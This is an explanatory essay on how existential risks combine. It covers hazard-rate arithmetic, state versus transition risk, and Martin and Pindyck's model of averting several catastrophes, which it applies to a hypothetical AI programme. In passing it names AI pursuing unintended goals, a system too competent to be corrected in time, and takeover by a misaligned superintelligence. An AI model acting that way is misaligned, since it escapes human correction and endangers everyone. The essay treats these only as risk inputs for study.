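# Several catastrophes at once: whether AI raises or lowers total existential risk

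## How several catastrophe risks add up over time

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, an asteroid impact or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each cause one. Total existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe from any cause. AI is unusual among these causes because it could also make a pandemic or a nuclear war more likely, or help people prevent one. Economists and philosophers have therefore asked whether building advanced AI raises or lowers total risk, and whether building it sooner is more dangerous than building it later.

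In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put total existential risk over the coming century at one in six. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, gives the two largest parts of Ord's figure: about 10% for unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and about 3% for engineered pandemics. These figures are one person's considered judgement, since there are no past human extinctions to count, but they are good enough to show how the arithmetic works.

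### Disasters with and without a recovery

The Black Death killed around one in three Europeans, and the influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. Neither was an existential catastrophe, because the survivors rebuilt. The Australian Treasury lecture draws the line with a standard formula from welfare economics:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

W is the welfare of the whole future, E marks an expected value, c_t is consumption in year t, and u is the welfare people get from it. The discount rate ρ is the annual rate at which future welfare counts for less than present welfare. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A depression or an ordinary pandemic lowers c_t for some years, and then it recovers. Extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, so every later year adds nothing to the sum.

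Extinction is the clearest kind of existential catastrophe but not the only one. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and some dystopias. Definitions also differ on whose future is at stake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, while *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) deliberately limits its definition to humanity. The difference matters especially for AI because, under Bostrom's definition, a flourishing machine civilisation that outlived its makers might not count as a catastrophe.

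Analysts usually treat all existential catastrophes as equally bad, because each destroys nearly everything that could have followed. EA Forum's *Total existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for people who study how to do the most good, gives this as the reason the risks can be compared by probability alone. The comparison works only if each probability covers existential outcomes alone. A nuclear war that killed half the world's population would be existential only if the other half never recovered, so the probability to add to the total is much smaller than the probability of a nuclear war. The same is true of pandemics.

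### Hazard rate, survival and cumulative risk

The hazard rate, written λ, is the probability per year that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Suppose λ stays at 0.1%. Humanity then has a 99.9% chance of surviving one year, a 0.999² chance of surviving two, and a 0.999¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 90.5%, of surviving a century. The risk over the century is about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 100 × 0.1% = 10% because a catastrophe can end the world in a given year only if none has ended it before.

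Hazard rates need not stay constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic study of technology and survival, use a formula that covers the general case. With their symbol for the hazard rate changed to λ, the probability of surviving to year t is:

S_t = e^(−X), where X = ∫ λ_s ds from 0 to t

(S_t was 1 or 0 in the welfare formula; seen from today it is a probability.) X is the cumulative risk, the hazard rate summed over time, or the area under a graph of the hazard rate. Despite its name, it is not a probability and can exceed 1. At a constant 0.1% a year the two quantities start out close together and then part:

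| Years | Cumulative risk X | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on how far extinction risk should reduce the weight given to the distant future, traces the 0.1% rate to the Stern Review, the British government's report on the economics of climate change. The review used the rate to allow for the possibility that future people will not exist. The essay points out that even this small rate leaves humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years.

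Any constant hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard X stays finite, which requires the hazard rate λ to fall towards zero fast enough. If λ starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, successive centuries add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on to X, which approaches 0.2. Humanity then has an 82% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. If λ instead falls in proportion to 1/t, X grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain, even though λ approaches zero.

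Natural dangers add little to X. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural hazard rate is below one in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01% per century. The estimate is based on the record of large natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species typically survive. Ord's one in six, spread evenly over a hundred years, would be about 0.18% a year, more than 1,500 times the upper limit for natural risk. On his view, then, almost all of X comes from dangers that people have made or will make.

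### Why 10% and 3% make 12.7%

Two risks are independent if learning about one gives no information about the other. The chance of surviving several independent risks is the product of the chances of surviving each. If the risk is 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, humanity survives both with probability 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.873, so the combined risk is 12.7%. Adding the two risks gives 13%, which is 0.3 percentage points too high because it double-counts cases in which either catastrophe would have caused extinction, and humanity can go extinct only once.

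Unlike probabilities, hazard rates can be added. The combined hazard rate from pandemics and nuclear war is the sum of their separate rates, and their cumulative risks add in the same way. A 10% probability corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.105, and a 3% probability to 0.030. Their sum is 0.136 (calculated before rounding), which converts back to a probability of 12.7%. Adding the probabilities directly is a reasonable approximation only when they are small. For example, two independent risks of 50% give a combined probability of 75%, not 100%.

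The overlap also means that the benefit of removing one risk depends on the background risk, which is the risk from all other catastrophes. If the background risk is 3%, from pandemics, eliminating a 10% AI risk lowers the total from 12.7% to 3%, a reduction of 9.7 percentage points. If the background risk is 50%, eliminating the same AI risk lowers the total from 55% to 50%. The reduction is only 5 points because in half the cases where AI would have caused a catastrophe, something else would have caused one anyway.

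Real risks are unlikely to be fully independent. Bitter rivalry between states, for instance, could make both careless AI development and biological weapons more likely, so the two dangers would tend to occur in the same possible futures. The total in the example would be 10% if every future with a pandemic catastrophe also had an AI catastrophe, and 13% if the two never coincided, so this kind of dependence can change the total by at most three points. AI could change the total much more if it directly affected the 3% probability of a pandemic catastrophe.

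### State risk and transition risk

How much risk a delay adds depends on the kind of risk. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition, while a transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving from one condition to another. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and illustrates state risk with asteroids. As long as nobody can deflect them, each further year of exposure adds to the cumulative risk, so a large impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029.

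Building the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is the standard example of a transition risk. If the one-time risk of that transition, p, is 10%, it is 10% whether the transition happens in 2030 or 2040, unless something changes it in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point to the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of risky discoveries, in which each new technology is a pull of the trigger. In that model, developing a technology sooner doesn't change the odds of catastrophe, and the only way to avoid the risk is never to develop it.

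The chance p may change with the date of the transition. Ten years of safety research could lower it, but it could rise if more groups, including less careful ones, learned to build such systems in that time. Waiting therefore does not necessarily increase or reduce a transition risk.

Suppose that p is 10%, that all other dangers together have a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, and that surviving the AI transition would end those dangers. If the transition happens today, the total risk is 10%. If it happens in ten years with p unchanged, humanity must first survive ten years of the other dangers, and the total is about 10.9%. To offset this added risk, p must fall to about 9.1% over the ten years, a break-even rate of roughly 0.09 percentage points a year. If the other dangers would instead continue at the same rate after the transition, humanity would face those ten years of background risk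 in either case, and the delay would add nothing to the total.

The division into state risks and transition risks is a simplification. The EA Forum entry associates state risks with nature and transition risks with human activity, and concludes that most existential risk comes from transitions because human activity poses the larger danger. This inference is weak because human activity also creates state risks. Nuclear weapons arrived through a transition in 1945, but the arsenals have posed a state risk ever since. Knowledge of how to engineer a pathogen likewise persists once someone has it. Research can pose either kind of risk. In slides on their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) class work in a frontier virology laboratory as transition risk, because the danger comes from new experiments and would stop if the experiments stopped.

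The risk from AI may not fit into a single probability, p. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* separates decisive catastrophes, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up over time. Accumulative risk is more like a hazard rate than a single gamble, and it would not end if humanity survived the arrival of superintelligence.

### Four ways AI enters the sum

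A single formula can hold the pieces. Let T be the number of years until the AI transition and H the number of years under consideration. Let λ₀ be the background hazard rate before the transition and λ₁ the post-AI hazard, the annual catastrophe risk that remains once humanity has survived the transition. If the risks are independent and each hazard rate is constant, then:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − p) · e^(−λ₀T − λ₁(H − T))

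The term p is the risk that AI itself causes a catastrophe. The usual worry is that a system will pursue the wrong objective so competently that people can't correct it in time. Estimates of p vary widely. The Australian Treasury lecture reports a survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked three differently worded questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer to each was either 5% or 10%.

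AI can also worsen other risks, which raises λ₀, λ₁ or both. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that causal pathways already run from AI systems to existential risks, without assuming hypothetical future capabilities. They connect these pathways to subjects including social media recommendation, surveillance and cyberwarfare. The EA Forum, following Ord, uses "risk factor" to mean anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it would be the catastrophe itself.

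AI can also be what Ord calls a "security factor", which lowers the probability. It might speed up the design of vaccines or the detection of a new disease. Often the same advance can both raise and lower risk. For example, better biological modelling helps people who design vaccines and people who design pathogens. The Australian Treasury lecture therefore makes extinction risk depend on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and describes the problem as the first growing faster than the second. The formula uses the net effect on λ₀ and λ₁.

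Finally, AI can change how long the world is exposed to the other dangers. An earlier transition replaces years at the present hazard rate with years at the post-AI rate, which lowers cumulative risk if the post-AI rate is lower and raises it if that rate is higher.

Ord's two figures show how these effects compare in size. If pandemics are the only background risk, at a steady 3% per century, the total risk over a hundred years without AI is 3%. Adding an AI transition with a p of 10% raises it to 12.7%. If AI also doubled the pandemic hazard for the whole century, the total would be 15.3%. If AI instead ended that hazard after fifty years, the total would be 11.4%. Even if AI ended it on the first day, the total would be 10%, more than three times the risk without AI.

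A longer horizon reverses the result. At 3% per century, pandemics alone reach a 10% risk after about 350 years and a 26% risk after a thousand. Somebody who cares about the next millennium would, on these figures, accept the 10% gamble if it really did end the other danger. In general, and provided AI leaves the hazard before the transition as it was, building it gives a lower total risk than never building it when:

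−ln(1 − p) < (λ₀ − λ₁)(H − T)

The left side is the cumulative risk of the transition. The right side is the cumulative risk that the transition removes afterwards. If λ₀ is zero, the right side cannot be positive and AI can only raise total risk. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) observe that a growing literature on technology and existential risk makes this assumption, that technological stagnation is perfectly safe. Once some risky technology already exists, whether AI raises or lowers total risk depends on how large p is, how much of the background hazard AI removes or adds, and whether p would fall quickly enough during a delay to offset the risk from the extra years of exposure.

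## Martin and Pindyck: the value of averting one catastrophe among several

Background risk lowers the benefit of eliminating any one extinction risk, but it usually raises the benefit of averting a catastrophe that leaves people alive but poorer. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show why in *Averting Catastrophes*, an economics paper on which disasters a government should prevent. They do not consider AI, but their method suits any technology that prevents one catastrophe while making another more likely.

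Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, which is the largest share of consumption, now and forever, that society would give up to avert it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis considers each project separately and approves it if the benefit exceeds the cost. This works for a dam or a road, but preventing a global catastrophe may cost several per cent of all consumption, which leaves society less to spend on preventing the next one.

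### Two disasters at a known date

The simplest case has two dates, today and a future date T. Consumption is 1 today and will be 1 at T if nothing goes wrong. Two catastrophes will certainly strike at T unless society prevents them, and each halves consumption.

How bad this is depends on risk aversion, η, which measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. At η = 2, somebody whose consumption halves values an extra unit four times as much as before. The utility of consuming C is then −1/C, and welfare is the sum of the utilities at the two dates, with no discounting:

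| Catastrophes that strike | Consumption at T | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| One | 0.5 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| Both | 0.25 | −1 − 4 = −5 |

Giving up a share w of consumption at both dates divides these welfare figures by 1 − w. If only one catastrophe threatens, welfare is −3 if society does nothing and −2/(1 − w) if it gives up w to avert the catastrophe. The two are equal when w is about 0.33, which is society's willingness to pay. If the second catastrophe also threatens and nobody prevents it, averting the first changes welfare from −5 to −3/(1 − w), and willingness to pay rises to 0.40. Averting both changes welfare from −5 to −2/(1 − w), so willingness to pay for both is 0.60.

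The second catastrophe changes the value of averting the first in two ways. It leaves less to lose, since halving consumption destroys 0.5 units when consumption is 1 but only 0.25 when it is already down to 0.5. It also leaves people poorer, so each unit matters more to them. The second effect is larger whenever η is above 1, and economists who study financial markets and growth usually put η between 2 and 5. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in the working-paper version, *Averting Catastrophes*, give a case with η = 0, where an extra unit is worth the same to rich and poor and only the first effect remains. In this case, a second catastrophe that halves consumption lowers the willingness to pay to avert a 60% loss from 0.30 to 0.20.

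Averting both catastrophes is worth 60% of consumption, less than the sum of the separate values of 40% each. A society that has paid 40% to avert one catastrophe has 60% of its consumption left. Averting the other, now the only one it faces, is worth a third of that, or 20% of the original consumption, which brings the total to 60%.

Suppose that averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because averting one catastrophe on its own is worth 40% of consumption. Doing nothing gives welfare of −5, averting one catastrophe gives −4.62 and averting both gives −4.73. The best policy is therefore to avert one and accept the other, even though the two are identical. Once society has averted the first, averting the second is worth only 33% of remaining consumption but still costs 35%.

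### Random arrivals and proportional losses

In the full model, catastrophes of several types arrive at random and can recur, as pandemics do. Type i arrives at a rate of λᵢ a year, so λ = 0.02 means once every fifty years on average. Each arrival permanently multiplies consumption by a random fraction zᵢ between 0 and 1. Consumption otherwise grows at a rate g, society discounts future welfare at a rate ρ, and the types are independent of one another. The paper uses a tool from probability theory, the cumulant-generating function, to add up expected welfare over all future years. Rearranged, its formula is:

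W = −1 / [(η − 1) · D]

D = ρ + g(η − 1) − (λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + … + λ_N a_N)

aᵢ = E[zᵢ^(1−η)] − 1

The weight aᵢ measures how much harm one catastrophe of type i does. If the catastrophe always halves consumption, the weight is 1 at η = 2 and 7 at η = 4. D works like a discount rate. Impatience (ρ) and growth (g) make distant losses matter less, while catastrophes make them matter more, so a higher D means higher welfare. If catastrophes are so frequent or severe that D falls to zero, expected losses grow as fast as discounting shrinks them, and welfare is minus infinity.

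Eliminating type i takes λᵢaᵢ out of the sum. Willingness to pay, wᵢ, is the sacrifice that exactly cancels this gain:

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 = λᵢaᵢ / D

Bᵢ is the benefit of eliminating type i, measured in utility instead of consumption. If prevention requires a permanent tax on consumption at a rate τᵢ, its cost in the same units is:

Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

Every Bᵢ has the same denominator, so the benefit of eliminating several types is simply the sum of their Bs. An additional catastrophe in the background lowers D and therefore raises every B. Costs behave differently, because each new tax falls on what the earlier taxes have left. Two projects multiply consumption by (1 − τ₁)(1 − τ₂), and their combined utility cost is (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂) − 1. Martin and Pindyck sum this up as "benefits add, costs multiply". The best set of catastrophes to eliminate is the one that maximises

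V = (1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

where V = 1 for doing nothing.

### The hurdle for a second project

Suppose society has already decided to avert catastrophe 1. Averting catastrophe 2 as well raises V only if

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

An ordinary test would require only that B₂/K₂ exceed 1. Here, the more valuable the first project is, the higher the hurdle for the second. In one of the paper's examples, η is 3, averting the first catastrophe is worth 60% of consumption, and averting the second is worth 20% and costs 10%. The second project costs half what it is worth, so it passes the ordinary test. But B₁ is 5.25, which raises the hurdle to 6.25, and B₂/K₂ is only about 2.4. After paying for the first project at its full value, society would give up at most about 4% of its remaining consumption for the second.

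Choosing the best project first and then working down the list can also go wrong. Martin and Pindyck take three catastrophes with η = 2. Averting the first is worth a half of consumption and costs a third, so B = 1 and K = 0.5. Averting either of the others is worth three eighths and costs a fifth, so B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. The possible choices compare as follows:

| Catastrophes averted | Share of consumption spent | V |
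|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 |
| First only | 33% | 1.33 |
| Second only | 20% | 1.28 |
| First and second | 47% | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 36% | 1.41 |
| All three | 57% | 1.37 |

The best set to avert is the second and third catastrophes, even though the first is the best single choice. Somebody who begins with the first will add the second, because its ratio of 2.4 exceeds the hurdle of 2, and then stop at 1.39, because the hurdle for the third is 2.6. The second and third together cost little more than the first alone and bring a larger benefit, 1.2 against 1. Once both are chosen, the hurdle for adding the first is 2.2, and its ratio is only 2.

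There is no general shortcut for finding the best set. With N catastrophes there are 2^N possible sets to compare, or 128 for seven, but a few rules narrow the search. A project never belongs in the best set if it costs more than society would be willing to pay for it on its own. If a project belongs, so does any other project with a higher benefit and a lower cost. When η is high enough, the best policy averts exactly one catastrophe, the one with the largest (1 − τ)/(1 − w).

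Small catastrophes cause the same difficulty if there are enough of them. Suppose that averting each of a large number of identical catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Ordinary analysis recommends averting them all, which would eventually use up nearly all consumption. The best number to avert is

m = 1/log(1 + K) − 1/B

which is 17 at η = 2, 9 at η = 3 and 6 at η = 4. (For η = 4 the published text prints K as 0.031. This appears to be a misprint for 0.046, because 0.031 is the value at η = 3 and would give about 17 projects instead of 6.) Many small projects can also crowd out a large one. At η = 4, if society can avert many catastrophes worth 1% each at a cost of 0.5% each, a large project that costs 5% must be worth about 8.7%, not just over 5%, to belong in the best set.

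### When ordinary cost-benefit analysis works

The interaction disappears when η = 1 (log utility). Losing 10% of consumption then reduces utility by the same amount whether people are rich or poor, so neither background catastrophes nor other taxes affect the decision. Society should avert every catastrophe for which its willingness to pay exceeds the cost of averting it. This ordinary cost-benefit test is also a good approximation when the projects' combined benefits are small.

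Martin and Pindyck acknowledge another exception. If both the benefits and the costs of prevention were changes in the growth rate, the problem would again separate into independent decisions. They instead assume that prevention takes a fixed share of consumption each year, because this is the conventional assumption and, in their view, the more realistic one. It seems reasonable for inspecting cargo or stockpiling vaccines, which need a budget every year. It is more doubtful for restrictions on research, whose main cost may be slower growth, and a policy to slow AI would be partly of this kind.

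### Seven catastrophes

To show how the method might work in practice, Martin and Pindyck fill in rough numbers for seven catastrophes, with ρ and g both at 2% a year. They assume a power distribution for the share of consumption that survives each event. Its parameter β sets the expected loss, which is 1/(β + 1), and the weight becomes:

a = (η − 1)/(β − η + 1)

| Catastrophe | λ per year | Expected loss | Cost τ | w at η = 2 | w at η = 4 | Avert at η = 2? | Avert at η = 4? |
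|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | No | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3.0% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Yes | No |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1.0% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1.0% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No | No |

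Every one of these projects is worth more than it costs, at both values of η, but society should not carry out all seven in either case. The seven separate values at η = 4 add up to 91% of consumption, while the value of averting all seven together is only about 43%. (The table in the paper prints 44.2%, but the utility benefit of 4.415 printed beside it implies 43.1%.)

Climate and bioterrorism swap places when η rises from 2 to 4, because the increase multiplies the climate weight by nine and the bioterrorism weight by only about three. On these numbers, a climate catastrophe is rare and severe, while a bioterrorist attack is ten times as frequent and much milder. Some of the choices are close. At η = 4, storm protection has a benefit-cost ratio of 4.69, just under the hurdle of 4.78, so a slightly cheaper programme would have passed.

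The inputs are much less certain than the method. For pandemics, Martin and Pindyck found authors who called a major outbreak likely but none who gave a probability, so they assumed roughly a 20% chance per decade. They took a death rate of 3.5%, within the range for the 1918 influenza, and multiplied it by five to express deaths as lost consumption. The multiplier, from their separate work on deaths, reflects how much more people will pay to avoid a risk of dying than to avoid an equal percentage loss of income. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged one estimate of about 50% per decade with others near 5%.

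They gave bioterrorism the same frequency as nuclear terrorism and assumed that it would kill few people, doing its damage mainly through panic and lost trade. An engineered pandemic that killed millions would be closer to their mega-virus, and if bioterrorism were modelled that way, the advice not to avert it at η = 4 would probably no longer hold. They also left out nuclear war, asteroids and nanotechnology, which they considered catastrophic but much less likely. The table therefore illustrates how the choices interact, but it is a poor guide to which catastrophe to spend money on first.

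### Partial prevention, linked catastrophes and good events

Few policies eliminate a danger completely, so Martin and Pindyck model partial prevention by splitting a catastrophe into two imaginary types of equal severity. A policy that cuts the arrival rate λ by a share q eliminates the first type, which arrives at rate qλ, and leaves the second, which arrives at rate (1 − q)λ. The utility benefit is then exactly qB, but willingness to pay falls less than proportionally. At η = 2, halving the mega-virus rate is worth 8.6% of consumption, more than half of the 15.9% for eliminating it, because each further cut in consumption lowers utility more than the last.

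Suppose also that society can choose q freely, and that cutting the rate in two steps costs the same as cutting it in one. The best policy then usually eliminates some catastrophes entirely, ignores others and partly prevents at most one. The option of partial prevention can change which catastrophe society should avert completely. In one of the paper's examples, catastrophe 1 has B = 8 and K = 0.4, and catastrophe 2 has B = 36 and K = 4. If prevention is all or nothing, society should avert catastrophe 2 and leave catastrophe 1. If partial prevention is possible, it should avert catastrophe 1 completely and cut the rate of catastrophe 2 by 37%.

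One policy may also act on several dangers. Better intelligence work, for example, might reduce both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism. The two then count as a single catastrophe with an arrival rate of λ₁ + λ₂. Its severity is sometimes that of a nuclear attack and sometimes that of a biological one. A policy that partly reduces both requires the same splitting as before.

The formula also covers events that raise consumption, such as a breakthrough from basic research. Benefits still add and costs still multiply, but good events count for less than bad ones of the same proportion. A doubling of consumption has a weight of 0.5 at η = 2, against 1 for a halving. At η = 4 the weights are 0.875 and 7, so it would take eight equally likely doublings to justify the risk of one halving. The weight of a gain never reaches 1, however large the gain, but the weight of a loss can grow without limit.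 A technology that could bring either great wealth or great losses is therefore much less attractive to a society with high risk aversion.

### An AI programme that makes pandemics rarer

Martin and Pindyck treat policies that reduce one or more dangers. The same algebra covers a policy that reduces one danger and adds another, because only the sum of the λa terms enters D. Consider an AI programme that halves the arrival rate of mega-viruses from 0.02 to 0.01 a year but adds a new AI catastrophe with an expected loss of 20%. These figures for AI are invented, and neither they nor the results come from the paper. An expected loss of 20% means β = 4, against 5 for the mega-virus:

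| Catastrophe | β | Weight at η = 2 | Weight at η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 5 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| AI catastrophe | 4 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 3/1 = 3 |

The programme breaks even when the harm it adds equals the harm it removes:

λ(AI) × a(AI) = 0.01 × a(virus)

At η = 2 this gives λ(AI) = 0.01 × 0.25/0.333 = 0.0075 a year, or one AI catastrophe every 133 years on average. At η = 4 it gives 0.01 × 1.5/3 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. The programme is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an AI catastrophe in its first ten years is below about 7% at η = 2, or about 5% at η = 4. Greater risk aversion lowers the acceptable rate because the AI catastrophe is the more severe of the two.

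The result is sensitive to that severity:

| Expected loss from the AI catastrophe | Break-even rate at η = 2 | Break-even rate at η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 20% | 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| 24% | 0.0054 | 0.0008 |
| 25% | 0.0050 | 0 |

An AI catastrophe milder than the mega-virus becomes more acceptable as η rises, since society is then more anxious to avoid the virus. At a 25% expected loss and η = 4, the formula gives the AI catastrophe infinite weight, so no reduction in pandemics could compensate for it. This happens because, at these values, the power distribution makes losses close to 100% too likely for expected utility to be finite. The infinite weight is also a sign that the model cannot represent extinction, which would reduce consumption to zero.

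The other catastrophes don't affect these break-even rates, because both sides of the comparison share the same D, but they do affect how much averting a catastrophe is worth. If η is 2 and an AI catastrophe with a 20% expected loss arrives at a rate of 0.005 a year, averting it is worth 4.2% of consumption when it is the only danger and 6.3% when the paper's seven catastrophes are also present. Adding the AI catastrophe to those seven raises the value of eliminating mega-viruses from 15.9% to 16.8%. At η = 4, the seven catastrophes already bring D close to zero, and adding this AI catastrophe without reducing the others would make expected welfare minus infinity.

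A steady arrival rate treats AI as a state risk. If the AI catastrophe is instead a transition risk, a single gamble taken today with probability p, the background does matter. The gamble multiplies the welfare total, which is negative, by 1 + p·a(AI), while halving the mega-virus rate raises D by 0.01 × a(virus). Setting the two effects equal gives:

p = 0.01 × a(virus) / [D × a(AI)]

With mega-viruses as the only other danger, the break-even p is 21% at η = 2 and 10% at η = 4. With all seven catastrophes, it rises to 28% and 34%. A more dangerous world lowers D and makes a lasting reduction in pandemics more valuable, while the proportional harm of the one-time gamble stays the same. These probabilities assume an expected loss of 20% that people survive, so they don't show how much extinction risk would be acceptable.

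Faster growth would also strengthen the case for the programme. Raising g by 0.1 percentage points a year increases the break-even arrival rate from 0.0075 to 0.0105 at η = 2, and from 0.005 to 0.006 at η = 4. The halving of pandemic risk is an assumption, and AI might instead make pandemics more frequent. Both terms would then be harms, and only faster growth or some other benefit could justify the programme.

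### Prevention spread over time

In Martin and Pindyck's model, society decides once and for all which catastrophes to avert. Most prevention is more gradual, so Tsur and Zemel (2016) adapted the model in *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*. In their version, each hazard rate depends on a stock, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, which society can reduce year by year by giving up some consumption. They kept η at 2 and looked for the level of effort society would eventually settle on.

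Martin and Pindyck found that a second threat can either increase or reduce the effort that society should devote to the first. In their numerical example, adding an identical threat raises the effort spent on each one if the threats are mild and lowers it if they are severe. The second threat doubles the danger, which favours more prevention, but it also doubles the cost of prevention, and each additional sacrifice hurts more as consumption falls. In another case, a mild threat on its own justified spending 40% of income on prevention. When a threat ten times as damaging was added, the best policy was to spend 50% on eliminating the new threat and cut spending on the mild one to 30%. These shares are far beyond any real budget, so the example shows only the direction of the effect. The result matches the earlier model's main point that a background threat makes prevention more valuable,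 but paying to prevent that threat leaves less for everything else.

Martin and Pindyck later turned to catastrophes that kill people. Their slides for a talk, *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes* (2017), start from the same conclusion, that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe whose prevention is worth more than it costs.

Economists have also begun to study how much reducing AI risk is worth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a benevolent planner who weighs faster growth after an AI takeover against existential risk, and concludes that reducing the risk is worth paying for even if its probability is low. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even without counting future generations. His rougher calculation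 suggests that 5% could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. A programme that large is subject to Martin and Pindyck's hurdle. If society were already averting the five catastrophes listed in their table as worth averting at η = 2, an AI programme costing 5% of consumption would need benefits of a little over 7% to be worth adding.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. Suppose the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%. Raising the first chance to 9% gives an overall survival probability of 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2%, although the second improvement looks far larger. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks they were least likely to survive.

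These starting probabilities are extreme, and in an online discussion of the study Elga agreed that the effect is modest when each risk is below 10%. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small increase in the first raises the chance of surviving both by 1.1 times as much as an equal increase in the second.

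## When the catastrophe is extinction: how other risks change the value of avoiding AI risk

Martin and Pindyck's 2015 model cannot include extinction, because when risk aversion η is above 1, a catastrophe that ends all consumption has infinite weight, however unlikely it is. At η = 2, utility is −1 when consumption is 1, −10 when consumption is a tenth, and −1,000 when it is a thousandth, and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

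A model with infinite losses can't be used to compare extinction risks. In such a model, society would give up almost everything to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. But if there were two such dangers, removing only one would achieve nothing, because expected welfare would be minus infinity either way. The losses are infinite because the model treats death as a life with no consumption, so economists who study fatal catastrophes instead give death its own finite value.

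### Putting a value on deaths

Martin and Pindyck later studied pandemics that kill people but leave survivors' consumption unchanged (*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, 2021). They valued each death using the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of dying. Economists estimate it from choices such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. Estimates usually fall between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, and Martin and Pindyck mostly use 7.

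The derivation appears in the working-paper version, Martin and Pindyck (2020), *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*. If u(C) is a person's utility while alive and s is the multiple of lifetime consumption, utility after death is:

v(C) = u(C) − s · C · u′(C)

Here u′(C) is the value of an extra unit of consumption. When consumption is 1, a death lowers utility by exactly s units, whatever η is. With s = 7 and η = 2, utility falls from −1 to −8, which is as bad as losing 88% of consumption. At η = 4, a death is as bad as losing 64%. (The draft's figure is equivalent to 58%, which does not follow from its formula.) At η = 2, a pandemic that killed 5% of people, roughly the death rate of the 1918 influenza, would be as bad as a 26% cut in everyone's consumption.

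On this basis, averting major pandemics is worth at least 10% of consumption every year. Part of that value comes from the background threat of economic disasters, as in the 2015 model. Willingness to pay to avert each catastrophe separately still can't simply be added together. If averting pandemics and averting economic disasters were each worth 10% of consumption, averting both would be worth less than 19%.

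The method works less well if everybody dies. At η = 2, it would make the death of the whole population only as bad as an 88% fall in consumption. But the value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks, and Martin and Pindyck point out that people might pay much more to avoid certain death. The term v(C) also includes the benefit that other people get from the dead person's wealth, which nobody would be alive to receive after extinction.

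### The extinction formula

A simpler approach is to count each year of human survival as worth a positive amount u and each year after extinction as worth zero. Suppose that AI poses a constant extinction hazard of λ_AI a year and all other dangers together pose λ_other. The probability that humanity is still alive in year t is then e^(−(λ_AI + λ_other)t), and discounting at the rate ρ reduces the value of that year by a further factor of e^(−ρt). Adding up all future years gives:

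V = ∫ u · e^(−(ρ + λ_AI + λ_other)t) dt = u/(ρ + λ_AI + λ_other)

Extinction risk therefore has the same effect on the value of the future as a higher discount rate. With λ_AI at 0.5% and λ_other at 1%, the formula gives these values:

| Dangers removed | Value at ρ = 1% | Gain | Value at ρ = 0.1% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40u | – | 62.5u | – |
| AI | 50u | 10u | 90.9u | 28.4u |
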